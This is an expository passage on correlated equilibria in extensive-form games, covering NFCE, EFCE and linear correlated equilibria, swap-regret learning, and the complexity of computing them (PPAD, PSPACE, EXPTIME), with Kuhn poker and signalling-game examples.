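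The two-coin scheme now works. A weak applicant sees only the weak type's letter, which matches the strong type's letter half the time. Either letter gives a 1/2 chance of acceptance, so the applicant has no reason to disobey. A strong applicant is certain to be accepted. If the mediator tells the company to accept, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, so accepting earns 20/3 on average, more than the 6 from rejecting. If the mediator tells the company to reject, the applicant must be weak. The applicant earns an average of 3.5 and the company 6.5, so both do better than in any NFCE.

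Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, because independent recommendations reveal nothing about the other players. Every NFCE is also an EFCE, because a player who cannot gain by deviating after seeing the whole plan cannot gain after seeing only part of it. An NFCE needs only one message to each player before the game begins, whereas an EFCE needs a mediator who stays available during play and can keep later advice secret.

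In 2008, Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel showed how to find an EFCE in polynomial time, for any number of players and with chance moves. The linear program has an unknown for every combination of plans, but few incentive constraints, because a player who considers disobeying at an information set has seen only the recommendations on the way there. The number of cases therefore grows with the number of sequences. Kuhn poker has twelve such cases per player, one for each action at each information set, compared with 64 whole plans. The dual program has few unknowns and many constraints, which the ellipsoid method can generate as needed.

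Players can also learn to reach an approximate EFCE through repeated play. Farina and colleagues give a method in which each player tracks how much they would have gained by obeying until a particular recommendation arrived and then switching to a fixed continuation. If all players use it for T rounds, the empirical distribution of their play is, with high probability, an EFCE up to an error of order 1/√T.

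### Too many unknowns and too many constraints

For an NFCE, the formula for μ stays the same, but a and a′ are now whole plans. If each of n players has M plans, there are

Mⁿ unknowns and nM(M − 1) incentive constraints.

The numbers of unknowns and constraints are both exponential in the size of the tree. Kuhn poker gives 4,096 unknowns and 8,064 constraints, or 1,728 and 4,734 with reduced plans. With a 52-card deck, there are about 4 × 10⁶² unknowns and twice as many constraints. These examples only illustrate the program's size. Nobody needs to solve the program for Kuhn poker, because a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium that is easy to compute and is already an NFCE.

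The alternatives a′ are the easier part of the problem. Once we fix a recommended plan and the probabilities of the others' plans, the most profitable alternative is an ordinary best response. The recursion from the linear program for zero-sum trees finds it with a few inequalities per information set. But the program needs one recursion for every recommended plan. The program would be small if we knew a short list of plan combinations that contained the support of an NFCE.

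### Learning with swap regret

Ordinary regret compares a player's results with what one fixed plan would have earned. Swap regret compares them with what the player would have earned under a rule that replaces each plan with another, such as "whenever I used plan 5, I should have used plan 9". If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record of their play is an NFCE up to an error of ε.

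Standard methods for N plans have an average swap regret of order √(N log N / T) after T rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows with N itself, whereas ordinary regret needs a number proportional to the logarithm of N. In 2024, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and separately Yuval Dagan and three co-authors, found methods that avoid this dependence. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, state their bound on average swap regret as

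log log(NT) / log T,

leaving out constants. To bring this down to ε, T has to be about (log NT)^(1/ε). For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in the size of the tree. But 1/ε is in the exponent, so halving the error roughly squares the number of rounds.

With a 52-card deck, the natural logarithm of N is about 72. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore constants, reaching an error of 1/4 takes at least 72⁴ rounds, or about 27 million, and reaching 1/10 takes at least 72¹⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. For ordinary regret, 3,600 rounds are enough to reach 1/10.

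Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that, in some game trees, every learner needs exponentially many rounds to bring average swap regret below some inverse power of the tree's size. The result relies on no unproved assumption, and it holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and an adversary fixes the sequence of payoffs in advance. It applies to learners that must handle any sequence of payoffs, so an algorithm that knows the whole game may still be able to compute an NFCE quickly by other means.

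### Correlated equilibria and fixed points

The same paper also studies computation by any method for polytope games, a wider class than game trees. In a polytope game, each player picks a point in a body defined by linear inequalities, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice when the others' choices are fixed. Game trees with perfect recall are the special case in which the bodies consist of realization plans.

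The argument starts from a simpler game with curved payoffs. Let f be a continuous function that maps a cube into itself. Player 1 picks a point x and wants it close to player 2's point y, while player 2 wants y close to f(x). In a Nash equilibrium x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f, and finding a fixed point is PPAD-hard.

In a correlated equilibrium, player 1's best choice is the average of the points y that may accompany his recommendation, and player 2's is the average of the points f(x) that may accompany hers. Every x that the mediator recommends is therefore an average of images f(x′) of other recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set with this property a fixed set. It need not contain a fixed point. For example, if f turns a disc by a third of a full circle, three equally spaced points on the rim form a fixed set, but the only fixed point is the centre.

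To recover a fixed point, they slow the function down so that it moves each point x only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). A cycle of k points under the slowed function spans a distance of at most kα, so its points are close enough that the displacements f(x) − x are nearly equal. These displacements add up to zero around the cycle, so each is nearly zero and every point is almost fixed. For fixed sets that are not cycles, they run several copies of the function at different speeds.

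This only works if the set is small compared with the required accuracy. Applying f repeatedly from any starting point easily produces about 1/ε points that form a fixed set up to an error of ε. The hardness results therefore limit the number of strategy combinations the mediator may use. For polytope games of description length N, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a correlated equilibrium with at most N^C combinations, for any fixed C, is PPAD-hard if the error has to be exponentially small. They extend this to errors of size N^(−c), for some c that depends on C, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which concerns circuits in which a small share of the gates may fail. OpenAI recently announced a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues treat the conjecture as an assumption until human experts have verified the proof.

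Neither result settles the question for game trees, because the proof constructs polytopes to fit the function f, and the polytope of realization plans in a game tree has a more restricted shape.

### Finding any NFCE is in PPAD

For two-player trees, finding an NFCE was already known to be in PPAD, since a Nash equilibrium will do. With three or more players, every Nash equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities. In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues proved that finding an exact NFCE is nevertheless in PPAD for any number of players with perfect recall. Their method takes six steps:

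1. Choose an error ε that is small enough for step 6. Its size depends only on the game.
2. Find behavioural strategies from which no player can gain more than ε. Kousha Etessami had shown that this is a PPAD problem.
3. Break each player's strategy into a lottery over a few pure plans. If dᵢ is the number of free probabilities in player i's behavioural strategy, dᵢ + 1 plans are enough.
4. Let the mediator draw from these lotteries independently. A recommendation then reveals nothing about the other players, so the result is an NFCE up to an error of ε.
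5. Shorten the list of plan combinations, which may be exponentially long when there are many players. Add the players one at a time and after each one discard combinations, while keeping the gain from every possible deviation the same.
6. Keep the shortened list but forget its probabilities. Solve a linear program for new probabilities that make the largest gain from disobeying as small as possible.

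In step 5, the gains after one recommended plan depend on at most dᵢ numbers, one for each independent direction in which the player can change their realization plan. Player i has at most dᵢ + 1 recommended plans, so there are at most dᵢ(dᵢ + 1) numbers to preserve for that player. By Carathéodory's theorem, the final list needs no more than

K = 1 + Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1)

combinations, which is at most quadratic in the number of endings.

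Step 6 turns an approximate equilibrium into an exact one. The smallest achievable gain is a fraction, and the numbers in the linear program limit the size of its denominator, so the gain is either 0 or at least 2ε. The probabilities from step 5 keep every gain at or below ε, so the minimum must be 0. The probabilities from step 6 are fractions and form an exact NFCE, even if every Nash equilibrium of the game has irrational probabilities.

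For Kuhn poker, dᵢ is 6 for both players, so K is 85. With two players, one can skip the shortening and use all 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. A 52-card deck needs at most 105 × 105 = 11,025 pairs of plans, out of about 4 × 10⁶² possible pairs. Even for the three-card game, the error ε has to be about 10^(−2,432). This is short enough to write down, but the 2024 learning methods could never reach that accuracy. Every step except step 2 takes polynomial time.

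### When the list has to be short

Cheval and colleagues also prove that, for two players, finding an NFCE is PPAD-complete if the equilibrium may use at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) combinations of plans, the number that steps 3 and 4 produce.

The proof starts from an r-by-r table in which it is hard to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. A public coin toss decides whether the players play this table or a matching game. In the matching game, each player chooses one of m labels, and player 1 wins if the labels agree, while player 2 wins otherwise. They choose the labels one binary digit at a time and stop at the first disagreement, so this part of the tree has only about 6m nodes.

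If either player could predict the other's label after seeing their own whole plan, one of them would switch. All m² pairs of labels must therefore occur with equal probability. The allowed list has (m + r − 1)² combinations, which is only slightly more than m² when m is much larger than r. Making the label pairs in the matching game equally likely takes up almost the whole list, which leaves little room for correlation between the two players' actions in the table. Those actions are nearly independent, so their separate probabilities form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table.

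The argument would not work for a longer list, which would leave room for correlation. Nobody has proved that finding an NFCE of a game tree is still PPAD-hard when the list may have any length, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known either, even for two players. It is also unknown whether the problem is hard under looser limits on the list's length, such as larger polynomials. Standard proofs of PPAD-hardness do not apply directly because they rely on problems whose solutions cannot be mixed, whereas any mixture of two NFCEs is another NFCE.

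### Finding the best NFCE

A mediator would usually want a good equilibrium, such as one with a high total payoff. The corresponding decision problem is whether some equilibrium reaches a given total. In the 2025 paper, Cheval and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard for NFCE in game trees, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

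Their construction starts from a logical formula with variables x₁, …, xₙ. One player's plan assigns true or false to every variable. Another player names a part of the formula that this assignment should satisfy. There is also one player for each variable, and chance picks a single spot check in each play:

- In a compatibility check, the named part of the formula must agree with the value of one variable.
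- In a knowledge check, the player for xᵢ must state the value of an earlier variable correctly.
- In a doubt check, the player for xᵢ can decline to bet or make a fair bet on the value of xᵢ. The mediator wants the player to decline.

To pass the knowledge checks, the mediator must include the values of x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ in that player's plan. The player therefore also knows them during the doubt check, and will decline to bet only if xᵢ is still equally likely to be true or false. The mediator must then use all 2ⁿ assignments with equal probability, and it can pass every check only if all of them satisfy the formula. If the doubt checks are removed for some variables, the mediator can choose the values of those variables. The game then encodes formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers, and deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete.

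As in the signalling game, the difficulty arises because the player sees the whole recommended plan at once. In an EFCE, the player would not see the advice for the knowledge checks during a doubt check. Two opposite assignments, each with probability 1/2, would then be enough to keep every bet fair.

Writing out the normal form and solving the linear program always finds the best NFCE, but takes exponential time. According to the November 2026 paper by Cheval and colleagues, Florian Horn has since proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for games with chance moves, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Some problems in EXPTIME are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so there is none for finding the best NFCE in these games either. NP-hardness or PPAD-hardness would rule out such an algorithm only under unproved assumptions.

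The next table compares these results with those for ordinary tables:

| Reaching a given total payoff | Game written as a table | Game tree with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, two players | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nash equilibrium, many players | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| NFCE | polynomial | EXPTIME-complete with chance moves |
| EFCE | same as NFCE | NP-complete; polynomial for two players without chance moves |

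The class ∃ℝ contains problems that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies within PSPACE. In games written as tables, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium, but in games written as trees it is harder to find, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

Kuhn's theorem helps to explain the reversal. In a tree with perfect recall, behavioural strategies describe any Nash equilibrium with a few unknowns per information set, however many plans there are. The best NFCE may need exponentially many combinations of plans, as in the game with 2ⁿ assignments, and no similarly short description preserves the incentives. The quadratic bound on the length of the list holds for some NFCE, but not necessarily for the best one.

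### Linear correlated equilibrium

Linear correlated equilibrium is less demanding than NFCE because it limits how a player may use the advice. It requires only that no player can gain by applying an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) to the recommended plan, where the map must turn each of that player's realization plans into a valid one.

Pollatos and Marchesi describe an equivalent version in which the player, before acting, may pretend to be elsewhere in the game and ask what the mediator would recommend there. The questions must follow one possible path through the player's decisions. A weak applicant can ask for the strong type's letter and send it. Under the two-coin scheme, this raises the applicant's average payoff from 3.5 to 5, so the scheme is not a linear correlated equilibrium. In the signalling game, a linear correlated equilibrium therefore offers no more than an NFCE,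 and the company always rejects.

In other games, a linear correlated equilibrium can be weaker than an NFCE. In Kuhn poker, player 1 could ask what the mediator would recommend with the Jack or with the Queen, but could not combine the two answers. A rule such as "call if the plan is to bet with the Jack and fold the Queen" depends on a product of two entries in the realization plan, so it is not linear. Every NFCE is a linear correlated equilibrium, and every linear correlated equilibrium is an EFCE.

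Gabriele Farina and Charilaos Pipis gave a polynomial-time method for trees in 2023, and later work has made learning faster. In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues give a method for any convex set of strategies with d dimensions. It keeps total regret against linear deviations over T rounds to order d√T, compared with at least d⁴√T for the earlier efficient method. They also prove that no learner can do better in general once T is large. The new method first has to rescale the strategy set to a rounder shape, which may be slow.

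These bounds hold against any opponent. If all players use the method of Pollatos and Marchesi in a tree with perfect recall, each player's total regret grows only in proportion to log T. The constant factor is n²M⁴, where n is the number of players and M is the largest number of complete action sequences any player has. This factor depends on the size of the tree rather than the number of plans.

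### An exception when everyone sees the state

Full NFCEs are easier to approximate in Markov games, a class of games with several moves. In a Markov game, all players see the current state and then act at the same time. Their actions determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study Markov games that last a fixed number of stages in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*. In one example, a traffic coordinator gives every self-driving car a complete routing policy before departure, and each car can inspect its policy before deciding whether to follow it.

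Backward induction, which seems the obvious method, can fail when players are recommended whole plans. Suppose player 1 can stop and take 5/4, or enter a second stage in which both players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If they both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If they both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Tossing a coin between the two concerts is a correlated equilibrium of the second stage and gives player 1 an average of 3/2, so by backward induction he should enter. But his recommended plan includes the choice of concert, so he knows it before he decides whether to enter. If it is Stravinsky, he expects only 1 from entering and prefers to stop.

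The solution is to use only correlated equilibria in which every recommendation gives a player the same expected payoff. Always choosing Bach is one such equilibrium, and player 1 then enters. If both concerts gave each player a payoff of 1, the coin toss would qualify too. The mediator also draws its advice for each state independently. A player who sees the advice for later states then learns almost nothing about how much those states are worth, so backward induction works again.

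To find such an equilibrium at a state, the algorithm tries every combination of expected payoffs on a fine grid and solves a linear program for each. With two players and steps of 0.01 between 0 and 1, that makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 programs. For S states, H stages, at most A actions and n players, the total running time is

S (AH/ε)^O(n),

apart from a factor for the length of the numbers in the input. For a fixed number of players, this is polynomial in 1/ε as well as in the size of the game, unlike the 2024 methods. When the number of players can grow or the error has to be exponentially small, finding an NFCE with independent advice for each state is PPAD-hard.

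The method depends on every player seeing the state, because it solves what follows each state as a separate game. In a tree with hidden cards, a player's information set can contain positions that follow different states, so one cannot solve what follows each state separately. Whether a comparable method exists for two-player trees with hidden information is an open question.
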